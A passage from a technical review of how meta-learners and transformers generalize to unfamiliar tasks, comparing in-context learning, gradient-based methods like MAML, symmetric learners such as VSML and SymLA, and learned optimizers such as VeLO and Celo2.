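- With many tasks from a wide cap, they learned new tasks across the whole sphere.

The result is fairly robust. Networks with two, three and ten layers all changed at about 120°, and a classification version at about 135°. For functions computed by a small neural network, the threshold was about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues sampled the weights. When they instead restricted the inputs to a cap and drew tasks from the whole sphere, they found a noisier change at about 105°. A network can therefore need variety in its inputs as well as in its tasks.

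Networks trained on caps of at least 45° also handled task vectors shorter than 1, but Goddard and colleagues do not claim that they handled longer ones. Longer vectors produce larger outputs, and Naim and colleagues' transformers did not predict values far beyond those in training. A transformer may therefore learn a general rule for the direction of a task vector without learning one for its length.

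### Falling back on familiar functions

All of these tests kept the form of the function the same, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed it in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* They trained one GPT-2 network on linear functions of 20 inputs, another on quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and a third on functions computed by small neural networks. They then gave each network examples from the other two families.

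Each network behaved as if the new data came from its own training family. As the number of examples grew, its error approached that of a model from the training family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. For the networks trained on linear and quadratic functions, error also spiked when the number of examples equaled the number of inputs, as it is known to do in linear regression.

This kind of failure can make extra data useless. The inputs were symmetric around zero, so they were uncorrelated with their squares, and the best linear fit to a quadratic function was zero everywhere. A network that keeps fitting linear functions to quadratic data will therefore move towards predicting zero as it sees more examples. An explicit gradient step would not fix this if the fitted model were also linear, but a gradient-based learner with a flexible network could fit the quadratic function.

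Wang and colleagues found that adding more tasks from the same family did not help. They conclude from theory and numerical experiments that a network trained on several families tends to use the one with the lowest error on the new task, which they call a "low-test-error preference". This produces a reasonable answer, but only from functions the network has already learned.

In-context learning can look more general than this because language models can classify with invented labels, such as "foo" for "positive" and "bar" for "negative". Wang and colleagues reproduced this ability in a small transformer. Each task required it to compute a hidden linear function of the input, then find an example in the context with the same result and copy its label. A network trained on a wide range of labels could use labels it had never seen, whereas networks trained on narrower ranges could not. When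 the hidden function became quadratic, however, training on a wide range of labels no longer helped, even though the context usually contained the right label.

Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024, was also tested on tasks where it had to give an antonym or a translation spelled backwards. It reversed the word in the question more often than the correct answer. On another task, a random linear rule assigned words to ten labels, and the model scored close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It did much better when the same word had already appeared with its label. Llama-3-8B is small and old by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about what newer models can do, but the experiment distinguishes copying a label from learning a rule.

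The two sets of experiments are compatible. In Goddard and colleagues' tests, the right answer was always a linear function, so a network that had learned to fit linear functions in general could succeed far from its training tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, no function in the training family could fit the data. Training on widely varied tasks can evidently enable a learner to handle parameters it has not seen, but training on varied functions from one family did not enable it to fit functions from another.

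### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2022 that some transformers carry out gradient descent in their forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. If so, the two designs would differ less, because a black-box learner might have learned the gradient step on its own and gained its advantages.

The claim is most exact for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that omits the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, write the prediction of such a layer in a form equivalent to

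ŷ = x*ᵀAc, where c = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The matrix A depends only on the trained weights, and c is an average over the examples in the context. If linear regression starts with all its weights at zero, the gradient of half the mean squared error is −c, so one gradient step with step size α gives the weights αc and the prediction αx*ᵀc. The layer makes the same calculation with the learned matrix A in place of α. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) proves that a gradient step is the best possible solution for one layer of linear attention.

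Even so, a gradient step with fixed weights does not extrapolate the way an explicit one can. Suppose the training inputs have variance 1 and the contexts are very long. Then c is close to the true task vector w, and the best A is close to the identity matrix, which leaves c unchanged. If the test inputs are twice as large, c approaches 4w, and every prediction is four times too big. More examples do not help, and the layer's step size and number of steps are fixed at test time, while MAML's can be changed. Least squares would still find w, because it corrects for the size of the inputs.

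The evidence is less clear for full-size transformers. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects that von Oswald and colleagues' abstract seems to promise an explanation of how GPT learns from a few examples, while the demonstration concerns regression problems. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead that transformers learn something closer to Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. A network that actually used Newton's method would adjust to larger inputs. However, the paper's experiments drew training and test data from the same distribution, where many algorithms give similar answers.

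Learned algorithms can also be imprecise. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that transformers' squared error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude higher than the error of simple algorithms such as gradient descent. The transformers struggled even to learn precise multiplication. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) points out that a network able to represent a precise, general algorithm may still fail to learn it from data.

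Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, made the most direct challenge. They trained transformers on linear functions of 20 inputs, with 40 examples per context, but restricted the inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. The transformers failed when test inputs filled all 20 dimensions, a change that least squares handles without retraining. Restricting the task vectors instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Even on inputs from the training distribution, the transformers' error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

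Hill and colleagues also found that the main directions in which the network's internal activations varied, measured by the top two singular vectors, stayed nearly the same across contexts from the training distribution but shifted on unfamiliar ones. A clearer pattern of this kind was closely associated with lower error, so it might help detect unfamiliar contexts.

They conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain what transformers do. Their results rule out textbook versions of both, which treat every direction alike, but not gradient descent with a learned matrix A. If the task vectors always lie in one subspace, anything in c that points outside it is sampling noise, and outer-loop training would favor an A that removes it. The network would then take a gradient step but still fail on any task that needed the missing directions.

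If a transformer's forward pass contains gradient descent, how well it extrapolates depends on what the outer loop did to A. Otherwise, the smoothness argument for gradient descent does not apply to transformers, and any extrapolation depends on whatever else they have learned.

### What the theory of task diversity assumes

Kwon and colleagues worked out what A becomes when the training tasks come from several separate subspaces. In the simplest case, half the task vectors come from each of two orthogonal 5-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. A vector with components in both never appears in training, so an ideal Bayesian learner would give it zero probability.

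Linear attention learns the mixtures anyway. With long contexts, its matrix A acts as a projection onto the 10-dimensional span of the two subspaces. The projection leaves every vector in the span unchanged, including the mixtures, so the only remaining error is the label noise. The layer extrapolates here because it has one matrix for all tasks and cannot represent the rule that a task belongs to one subspace or the other.

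Outside the span, the projection removes part of the answer. If the test tasks fill a subspace of dimension q tilted by an angle θ away from the training span, the expected error, noise aside, is

q sin²θ

With q = 10 and a tilt of 30°, this is 2.5, a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. The error grows smoothly with the angle, but no number of examples will bring it below this value.

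The theorems assume a single layer of linear attention with optimal weights, normally distributed inputs, orthogonal and equally common training subspaces, and contexts whose length goes to infinity, but Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer GPT-2 network. They also trained GPT-2 on three cosine functions, one at a time, and it then learned combinations of them. Combining known functions is therefore easier than Wang and colleagues' tests on an entirely new family might suggest.

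This explains Hill and colleagues' failures well, because their test tasks needed directions outside the training span, but it explains the spherical-cap results less well. The vectors in even a 15° cap span all ten dimensions, yet networks trained on that cap failed elsewhere on the sphere. A transformer apparently needs training tasks that span the new one, but those tasks may also need to be spread widely enough to keep it from learning a more restrictive rule.

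Performance also depends on how the training distribution spreads probability over tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), another theory of linear attention, separates the number of distinct training tasks from the directions in which they vary, and finds that the match between training and test tasks governs performance. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares light-tailed distributions with heavy-tailed ones, which make extreme tasks more common. Heavy-tailed training helped on tasks far from the usual ones only when there were enough training tasks, so a designer who wants wide coverage also needs more tasks.

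A more general result, from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, limits how fast error can grow when the task distribution changes from P to Q:

|error on Q − error on P| ≤ C · W(P, Q)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the tasks in P would have to move to become those in Q. The proof assumes that inputs and outputs are bounded and that neither the loss nor the prediction can change abruptly. The constant C grows with how sharply the prediction can change when the context changes.

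This bound limits only how much error grows with distance from the training distribution. It also applies to a network that ignores its examples and always predicts zero, so it is not evidence that a network has learned a general algorithm. In the version for a limited number of examples, adding examples shrinks one term of the bound but does not change the term for the shift in tasks.

Real transformers use softmax attention, where even staying inside the training span may not be enough. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a single softmax attention layer whose training inputs are always one of K orthogonal vectors. To answer a query, the layer has to attend to the examples with the same input and copy their label. At test time the tasks stay the same but the K vectors change.

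If the new vectors lie entirely outside the training span, the layer attends equally to every example and does no better than guessing. This can also happen inside the span. Suppose there are two training vectors and both rotate by 45°, so that one new vector points exactly between the old ones. For a query with that vector, Deng and colleagues' formula implies that the layer gives the matching examples no extra attention and averages the two labels. For the other new vector, it still finds the right match. This result does not conflict with Kwon and colleagues', because it concerns changed inputs and theirs concerns changed tasks. But it does show that the same training can leave a network reliable for one unfamiliar input and useless for another.

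Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, keep the Bayesian account and look for a way around its main limit. They assume a finite set of training tasks that can be distinguished by their examples. For any task in the set, the ideal learner's error falls exponentially with the number of examples, and a real model adds approximation error. No number of examples can help with a task outside the set.

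Such a task may still be a sequence of familiar ones. A model that has never seen a particular office procedure may be able to extract a field from a record, convert it and add up the results. If it performs these steps one at a time, it doesn't have to identify the complete task. Tong and colleagues bound the final error by the accumulated errors of the steps, so a single unfamiliar or unstable step can make the final result wrong. They assume that the model already has the right plan and don't explain how it would find one.

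## The case that shared structure matters more than gradients

Louis Kirsch and his co-authors have a different explanation for why gradient-based learners cope better with unfamiliar tasks. Backpropagation, which computes gradients in a neural network, treats every weight the same way, whereas a recurrent learner like RL² can treat each part of its memory differently. They argue that this uniform treatment keeps a learner from memorizing its training tasks. If they are right, a black-box learner with the same structure should also generalize, without backpropagation at test time.

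### One rule for every weight

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, start from the equations for one layer of a network. The layer has inputs x_a, outputs y_b and a weight w_ab from each input to each output. Leaving out nonlinear functions, a training step consists of

y_b = Σ_a x_a w_ab (forward pass)

e_a = Σ_b δ_b w_ab (backward pass)

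Δw_ab = −α x_a δ_b (update)

Here δ_b is the error signal at output b, e_a is the error signal the layer passes back to the previous layer, and α is the step size.

The update has the same form for every weight. The labels a and b only determine which two signals go into the formula, so the outer loop cannot give any single weight its own rule. The formula also works for a network of any size. An extra input adds a row of weights, which the existing rule can train without any new parameters.

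The order of inputs and outputs doesn't matter. If someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way, each weight receives the signals that another weight would have received. The starting weights are independent random draws from one distribution, so every arrangement of them is equally likely, and on average the network learns the shuffled task as well as the original. For reordered outputs, the loss must also treat all outputs alike, so that swapping two outputs swaps their gradients.

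RL² has none of these properties. In its simplest form, it updates each unit b of its memory by

h_b ← σ(Σ_a s_a v_ab)

where s lists the old memory, the observation, the last reward and the last action, and σ is a nonlinear function. The outer loop learns every v_ab separately, so it can write a different learning rule for each unit of memory and tie that rule to particular input positions. The number of inputs and actions is also fixed in advance.

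Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) also argue, in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, that a recurrent network has much more room for facts about its training tasks than for anything new. A network with 100 units has about 10,000 weights connecting its memory to itself, but only 100 numbers in which to store what it learns about a new task. Backpropagation has the opposite balance, because its rule is tiny and it learns every weight in the network.

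### When the first arm usually pays more

Kirsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-armed slot machine whose first arm pays much more on average in training. Suppose, for example, that in every training task the first arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the second pays 1 with probability 0.1. RL² does best by always pulling the first arm, whatever rewards it sees, and earns an average of 90 in 100 pulls. If the payout rates are swapped at test time, it still pulls the first arm and earns an average of 10.

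REINFORCE, by contrast, gives each arm a score and converts the scores into probabilities p₁ and p₂ of pulling each arm. If the arms pay at rates q₁ and q₂, the expected change in the first arm's score after one pull is

α p₁ p₂ (q₁ − q₂)

and the second arm's score changes by the opposite amount. Swapping the payout rates only reverses the sign. A learner that starts with equal scores therefore learns to prefer the second arm as quickly as it would have learned to prefer the first.

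The symmetric learner gets less reward than RL² on the training tasks. It chooses its first arm at random, for an average reward of 0.5, while RL² gets 0.9, and it keeps losing reward until it finds the better arm. The outer loop therefore favors the learner that ignores its rewards, and only restricting what the learner can represent will prevent this.

The random start matters as much as the symmetric rule. Kirsch and colleagues list MAML among the methods with these symmetries, and its update rule does have them. But the argument about order assumed random starting weights, and MAML's outer loop chooses them, so that argument no longer applies. On these slot machines, MAML would learn to start with a strong preference for the first arm. If its starting weights give the second arm a probability of 0.001, then p₁p₂ is about 0.001 instead of 0.25. After the swap, it would initially move towards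 the better arm about 250 times more slowly than a learner that starts with equal scores.

### Learning a loss function and starting afresh

*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) introduces MetaGenRL, which avoids this problem by discarding the policy after training. The outer loop learns only a loss function. In each new environment, a new agent with random weights trains by gradient descent on that loss.

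The loss function is a small LSTM that reads an episode backwards, so its output for each action can depend on what happened afterwards. At every step it receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time, and estimates of how much reward will follow. It outputs one number per step, and these sum to the loss. It processes each component of an action in the same way and averages the results, so it can handle robots with different numbers of joints.

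Kirsch and colleagues trained the loss function by running 20 agents at once in the training environments. Each agent had a critic, a network that predicts the future reward from an action. They took a gradient step on the policy using the learned loss, used the critic to estimate whether the new policy was better, and differentiated through both operations to improve the loss function.

They tested it on simulated control tasks: Cheetah (a running robot), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Lunar (a landing spacecraft). The table gives average scores and includes PPO, a hand-designed method, for comparison.

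| Training environments | Test environment | MetaGenRL | RL² | PPO from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar and Cheetah | Hopper (new) | 2363 | 5 | 1894 |
| Cheetah and Hopper | Lunar (new) | 18 | −479 | 187 |
| Cheetah and Hopper | Cheetah (familiar) | 2185 | 5180 | 1455 |

RL² did much better on Cheetah when it had trained there, but failed in both new environments. MetaGenRL learned in both, though its result on Lunar was poor by ordinary standards, since even a plain version of REINFORCE scored 120 there. Kirsch and colleagues found that some agents on Lunar got stuck early in training. They suspect that the loss function had lost its ability to train untrained agents, because the agents used to develop it had quickly become competent.

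The two methods also learned from very different amounts of experience. A new MetaGenRL agent trained for a million steps in the test environment, whereas the researchers trained RL² to carry its memory across only two episodes. The scores therefore measure whether each method can learn a new environment at all, not how well it would do given the same amount of experience as the other.

Kirsch and colleagues attribute MetaGenRL's generality partly to the separation between policy and learning rule. The outer loop can influence an agent only through the loss, so it cannot store a good policy for Cheetah. They also credit the small size of the loss function. It has about 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 for the policy and critic, which leaves it less room for details of the training environments.

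Further results from Kirsch and colleagues favor this explanation over varied training. A loss function trained on Lunar alone scored 2717 on Hopper and 4366 on Cheetah, higher on both than one trained on Lunar and Cheetah. Training on Cheetah, Hopper and two more robots, with 40 agents, lowered the score on Lunar from 18 to −148. They had expected more environments to help. They suggest that the loss function may be too simple to benefit, because it doesn't receive observations as input and so can't easily distinguish between environments.

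Separation is not enough, however. Evolved Policy Gradients, an earlier method, also learns a loss function and trains new agents with it. It scored badly even in its own training environments after up to a billion training steps, so the outer loop had evidently not found a useful loss. MetaGenRL still relies on backpropagation, so these experiments can't distinguish the effect of its symmetries from that of its gradients.

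### The same symmetries without backpropagation

Kirsch and Schmidhuber's VSML, short for Variable Shared Meta Learning, keeps the symmetries and removes the gradient calculation inside the network. It replaces each weight w_ab with a tiny LSTM that has its own memory h_ab. All the LSTMs share one set of parameters, and each updates its memory by

h_ab ← f(h_ab, m_a, n_b)

The forward message m_a replaces the input x_a, and the backward message n_b replaces the error signal δ_b. Each LSTM also sends messages, which the network sums over a or b as an ordinary layer does. Backpropagation is roughly the special case in which the memory holds a single weight and f adds −α m_a n_b to it. The outer loop can find a different f, but it must use the same one everywhere.

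In their experiments, f had about 2,400 parameters and the memories held about 257,200 numbers, a ratio like backpropagation's and unlike RL²'s. They first trained f to copy backpropagation. The resulting network learned to classify images using only forward passes, but less well than with real gradient descent, possibly because small copying errors accumulated.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber then trained f from scratch, and the outer loop found a different algorithm. When they showed it each of ten digits twice in a row, it almost always recognized the second copy after getting the first one wrong. Gradient descent learned almost nothing from the same 20 images. The learned rule also worked on pictures of clothing after training only on digits, while an ordinary recurrent meta-learner overfitted. VSML still receives one derivative, that of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, but it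 has to learn how to use it to change everything inside the network.

SymLA (Kirsch et al., 2021) applies this design to reinforcement learning without receiving even that derivative. Each small LSTM gets one component of the observation, a flag for whether the agent just took one particular action, and the last reward. The researchers compared SymLA with RL² in increasingly unfamiliar settings.

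On two-armed slot machines where neither arm was better on average, the two methods performed about equally, as expected when there is no order to memorize. SymLA can also run with more or fewer arms than it was trained on, though it does not always perform well. When trained with eight arms and tested with twelve, it had a regret (the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm) of 17 over 100 pulls, the same as when trained with twelve. But a version trained with two arms did far worse with eight or more, because it had learned a strategy specialized for two.

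The researchers then trained both learners on three classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and shuffled the observations and actions at test time. SymLA performed as well as before, but RL² failed. In a grid world with a heart worth +1 and a trap worth −1, RL² learned to go directly to the heart. When the researchers swapped the rewards, RL² kept collecting the heart and losing points, while SymLA learned to collect the trap.

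These results follow largely from the design, because swapping the rewards is equivalent to swapping two input channels, which SymLA cannot distinguish in advance. The experiments confirm that the outer loop can find a working learning rule under this restriction, which was not guaranteed. The drawback is that SymLA begins every lifetime in the grid world with a reward near zero, even when hearts are still rewarded, because it has to learn which object to collect.

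Only the last test went beyond relabeling and resizing. Kirsch and colleagues trained both learners in a grid world with frequent rewards and tested them on balancing the pole. SymLA did better than a random policy, but RL² did not. For this to work, they had to transform the grid world's observations with random linear maps during training, because those observations were all zeros and ones while the pole's position and angle vary continuously. SymLA's success therefore depended on added variety as well as symmetry, and the evidence comes from one pair of small environments.

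SymLA is also slow. With 16 units in each LSTM and one LSTM for every RL² parameter, it needs about 256 times as much computation as RL², although Kirsch and colleagues think fewer LSTMs may be enough.

### What symmetry cannot supply

SymLA is good evidence that a learner can handle shuffled inputs, new numbers of actions or swapped rewards without explicit gradients. On such tasks, much of the advantage of an explicit gradient step may come from the symmetric way backpropagation applies it.

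But a symmetric learning rule can still be a bad one. If we reverse the sign of α in the update equation, the rule still treats every weight alike, runs on networks of any size and ignores order, but it makes the network worse at every step. The descent inequality supports gradient descent, whereas SymLA has no guarantee of consistency and is supported only by its record on the training tasks.

These three symmetries also don't help with every kind of unfamiliar task. In the slope example, the learner has one input, one output and one weight, so there is nothing to share or shuffle. A perfectly symmetric black-box learner could still fail to predict a slope above 5. Symmetry helps when a task's parts are rearranged or their number changes, but a slope of 8 differs in magnitude.

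### Learned optimizers: gradients with a learned update

Learned optimizers offer a complementary test of the argument because they receive the task's true gradients but learn how to use them to update the weights. Most apply the same small network to every weight, so they have much the same symmetries as backpropagation. If gradients and symmetry were enough for extrapolation, these optimizers should work on networks much larger than the ones they were trained on.

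Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made the most ambitious early attempt, VeLO. They trained it on thousands of machine-learning tasks, using about 4,000 months of computation on Google's TPU chips. It did well on several kinds of model absent from its training, including networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. But it did worse than Adam, the standard hand-designed optimizer, on an image model with 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse at each step than an untuned optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step.

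VeLO also did worse on long training runs. Its own training had covered runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, it was far better than a tuned baseline for runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but its results got worse in absolute terms at 200,000 or more. VeLO takes the planned number of steps as an input, and it tended to diverge slowly when Metz and colleagues ran it past that number. When it took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately. Plain gradient descent's updates don't depend on how the weights reached their current values.

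In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four standard workloads. It had the lowest training loss on only one of them, even though the competing optimizers used default settings. The planned number of steps given to VeLO as an input also needed tuning. Lowering this input by 25 per cent enabled VeLO to reach the training target on one workload but made it miss the target on another.

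Later work got better results by learning less. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) trained an optimizer for 4.5 GPU hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks it had been trained on, without instability and with better results than Adam or VeLO. In a 50,000-step run on a large image model, 25 times longer than any run in its training, it also reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

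Celo2 learns the direction of an update but not its size. It divides each update by its root-mean-square size, then multiplies it by a step size that a person chooses and reduces over time. Moudgil and colleagues' earlier optimizer, Celo (2025), also learned the step-size schedule, and they blame this for its failure on large tasks.

In the slope example, which has one weight, dividing an update by its size leaves only its sign. Starting from 2.5 with a step size of 0.5, a learner that gets the sign right reaches a slope of 8 in eleven steps, whether the inputs are at x = 1 or at x = 3, where ordinary gradient descent diverged. But reaching a slope of 800 would take 1,595 steps, and a learner that doesn't land exactly on the answer will keep stepping back and forth across it until someone reduces the step size.

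This adds a fourth symmetry, to the scale of the update, and again a person built it in. But training variety also mattered. Moudgil and colleagues removed parts of a simpler version of Celo2 and measured the loss on a small language model. The loss rose from 3.81 to 3.96 without the division, and to 4.42 without a step that exposes the optimizer to gradients of many sizes by randomly rescaling the training networks' weights.

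It is also unclear how much the learned part contributes. The full Celo2 borrows a matrix operation from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. Moudgil and colleagues compared the two on a language model with 124 million parameters, using a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in applying this operation to a learned update instead of an average of past gradients. This version was ahead for most of the run, but its final loss was almost the same as Muon's (3.3559 versus 3.3564).

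*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of long runs to errors that accumulate. An error in one update changes the weights from which every later update starts, so the optimizer drifts into states that were rare in training. Standard training makes this worse by restarting each task from random weights, so the optimizer trains repeatedly on the early steps and little on the late ones.

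Their method, ELO, saves the state at which a training run reached its lowest loss and often resumes from there. Doing only this made training unstable, so ELO also has the learned optimizer imitate Adam or Muon at first, and only gradually lets it depart from them to lower the loss. Imitation alone brought a large improvement, and adding the saved states improved results further.

The gain was largest for a simple optimizer that applies one small network to each weight separately. An image model reached 32.1 per cent accuracy when this optimizer had been trained in the standard way and 75.2 per cent when it had been trained with ELO, compared with 74.0 per cent for a tuned version of Adam. The optimizer had the same architecture and received gradients in both cases, so neither its gradients nor its symmetries can explain the difference. Celo2 trained with ELO also outperformed Muon on language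 models of 30 million and 124 million parameters. Muon did better at 1.3 billion, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

A learned optimizer can instead keep gradient descent's guarantee if the outer loop has less freedom. WarpGrad, which Flennerhag, Rusu and colleagues (2019) presented in *Meta-Learning with Warped Gradient Descent*, inserts learned layers into the network and keeps them fixed while the other layers learn a new task. Backpropagating through the fixed layers has approximately the same effect as multiplying the gradient by a matrix P:

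θ′ = θ − αP∇L(θ)

For a small step, the loss falls by about α∇LᵀP∇L. This quantity is positive by construction for every non-zero gradient, unless the learned layers map some direction to zero. The outer loop can therefore control which directions the learner moves in fastest, but it cannot make a sufficiently small step increase the loss.

Flennerhag and colleagues contrast this with recurrent learned optimizers, which learn the whole update and have no such guarantee. As with CAVIA, though, gradient descent can't reach an answer that the fixed layers rule out.

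## Evidence from few-shot prediction

If an explicit gradient step helps on tasks outside the training distribution, gradient-based meta-learners should predict better than black-box ones on the same tasks. Two experiments that made this comparison had opposite results. In 2017, MAML outperformed two other meta-learners on sine curves and handwritten characters unlike those in training. In 2022, a transformer with fixed weights outperformed MAML on image datasets that neither had trained on.

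### Sine curves and distorted characters

Finn and Levine gave each learner five points from a sine curve and measured how well it predicted the rest. The training curves had amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and phases from 0 to π, and the test curves had amplitudes and phases up to twice those maximums. *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (2025) still uses the same training ranges.

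In their second experiment, Finn and Levine used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each learner received one drawing of each of five characters, then had to classify new drawings of them. Finn and Levine sheared or scaled the characters by varying amounts to make the tasks unfamiliar.

MAML, SNAIL and MetaNet, which uses an external memory to update a network's weights, did about equally well on tasks like those in training, but MAML did better on shifted curves and characters. Because the methods performed similarly on the familiar tasks, the gap suggests a real difference in extrapolation.

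The comparison is weaker evidence about black-box learners in general. Finn and Levine group MetaNet with the recurrent learners, but *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists it among the methods that learn an optimizer. SNAIL is therefore the only clear black-box learner in the comparison. The networks for the sine curves were also small. MAML's had two hidden layers of 100 units, and SNAIL's convolutions had 16 channels. For Omniglot, Finn and Levine ran each method's published code with its default settings, so the results do not show how well a larger or better-tuned SNAIL would have done.

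Another experiment tested whether MAML benefits from more gradient steps than it trained with. A network trained with five steps kept improving after the fifth, especially on curves outside the training ranges. The comparison was an ordinary network trained with a description of each task along with the input, then fine-tuned on the same five points. It easily overfitted on unfamiliar curves. Gradient descent alone was therefore not enough, and MAML's learned starting weights seem to have prevented overfitting during the extra steps.

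Finn and Levine gave MAML one example of each of 20 undistorted Omniglot characters and ran it for 100 gradient steps. Its accuracy on new drawings did not drop. A network with random starting weights learned the 20 examples perfectly but did very badly on new drawings. With five characters, MAML stayed stable for 100 steps even when it had trained with only one step.

### Why sine curves suit gradient descent

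The sine test is easier than its numbers suggest. A sine curve with amplitude A and phase γ is a weighted sum of two fixed curves:

A sin(x + γ) = (A cos γ) sin x + (A sin γ) cos x

Each task is therefore a point in a plane, with coordinates A cos γ and A sin γ. The training tasks fill half a disc of radius 5, except for a tiny gap at the center. Larger amplitudes move the point outward, while phases beyond π move it into the other half of the plane. Adding π to the phase just turns a training curve upside down.

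A network whose hidden layers computed sin x and cos x could fit any of the test curves by adjusting only two output weights. Gradient descent can move those weights above 5 or below zero. The features MAML actually learns are surely less simple, but the test curves are the same kind as the training curves.

SNAIL had to learn a rule for predicting from five points, and its training score did not depend on how that rule behaved outside the half-disc. It would not be surprising if the rule failed there, since Goddard and colleagues' transformers also did worse on the far side of a sphere when they were trained on only half of it. Large amplitudes could cause a separate problem. Naim and colleagues found that their transformers never predicted values much beyond the largest outputs in training. If SNAIL had a similar limit, its predictions would be badly wrong for amplitudes near 10, but Finn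 and Levine's results do not show whether it did.

The distorted characters are a different kind of shift because they change the inputs but not the number of classes or the labelling scheme. All three methods used the same design for their image-processing layers, so that design cannot explain MAML's advantage.

### A transformer trained on scrambled digits

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, trained a black-box learner on a much broader range of tasks. They made each task from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by multiplying every image by the same random matrix and shuffling the labels. The matrix turns each pixel into a random mixture of all the original pixels. Each new matrix and shuffle makes a new task, so one dataset can supply millions of tasks.

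GPICL, a transformer from Kirsch and colleagues, reads labelled examples and predicts the label of the next image. They gave it 99 examples from a task and scored its prediction for the hundredth. They tested it on new scrambles of MNIST and on datasets absent from training, including Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and CIFAR10 (color photographs). The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score about 10. SGD is stochastic gradient descent starting from an untrained network.

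| Learner | Inner loop | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 |
| MAML | Gradient descent from a learned start | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 |
| LSTM | Recurrent network | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 |
| GPICL | Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 |
| VSML | Many small LSTMs with shared parameters | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 |

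Each meta-learner's score is an average over at most 768 predictions, so a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. GPICL's lead over MAML is clear on Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST but not on CIFAR10.

MAML trailed GPICL by 20 points on MNIST, where the test used new scrambles of the digits MAML had trained on, and by 14 points on Fashion-MNIST. The shift to clothing did not cause MAML's deficit, so the table is weak evidence that MAML extrapolates badly. It mainly shows that this version of MAML learned scrambled images badly.

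Better evidence that GPICL itself extrapolates comes from Kirsch and colleagues, who trained another copy directly on the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. The copy trained on digits did just as well on clothing as this one, though the copy trained on clothing lost some accuracy on digits.

VSML, which shares one learning rule across the whole network, scored highest on every dataset in the table. That fits the argument that shared structure helps. But GPICL scored fairly close to VSML without it, so broad training can apparently replace much of the structure a designer would otherwise build in.

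### From memorizing to learning

GPICL only became a general learner when it had enough training tasks. Kirsch and colleagues varied the number of tasks and measured how much accuracy rose between the first prediction and the last. They found three phases:

- **Memorization.** With few tasks, the network recognized the training images immediately and gained nothing from the examples.
- **Task identification.** With more tasks, it used the examples to work out which training task it was facing, so it improved only on tasks it had seen.
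- **General learning.** With many tasks, it also improved on new scrambles and new datasets.

General learning required at least 8,192 tasks. Near this threshold, from about 6,000 tasks, whether a training run found a general solution or memorized depended partly on chance, and almost no runs fell in between. Goddard and colleagues' transformers changed in a similar way on linear functions, and with enough tasks they did better than a rule that picks whichever training task best fits the examples.

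Adding tasks also made training harder. In one run, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. During this plateau, the network memorized quirks of the training data, and its loss on new tasks rose. More tasks made the plateau longer, and some networks were still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. Using the same label order in part of every batch removed the plateau, apparently because it gave the network something easy to learn first. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that natural data such as language contain easy patterns that help in the same way.

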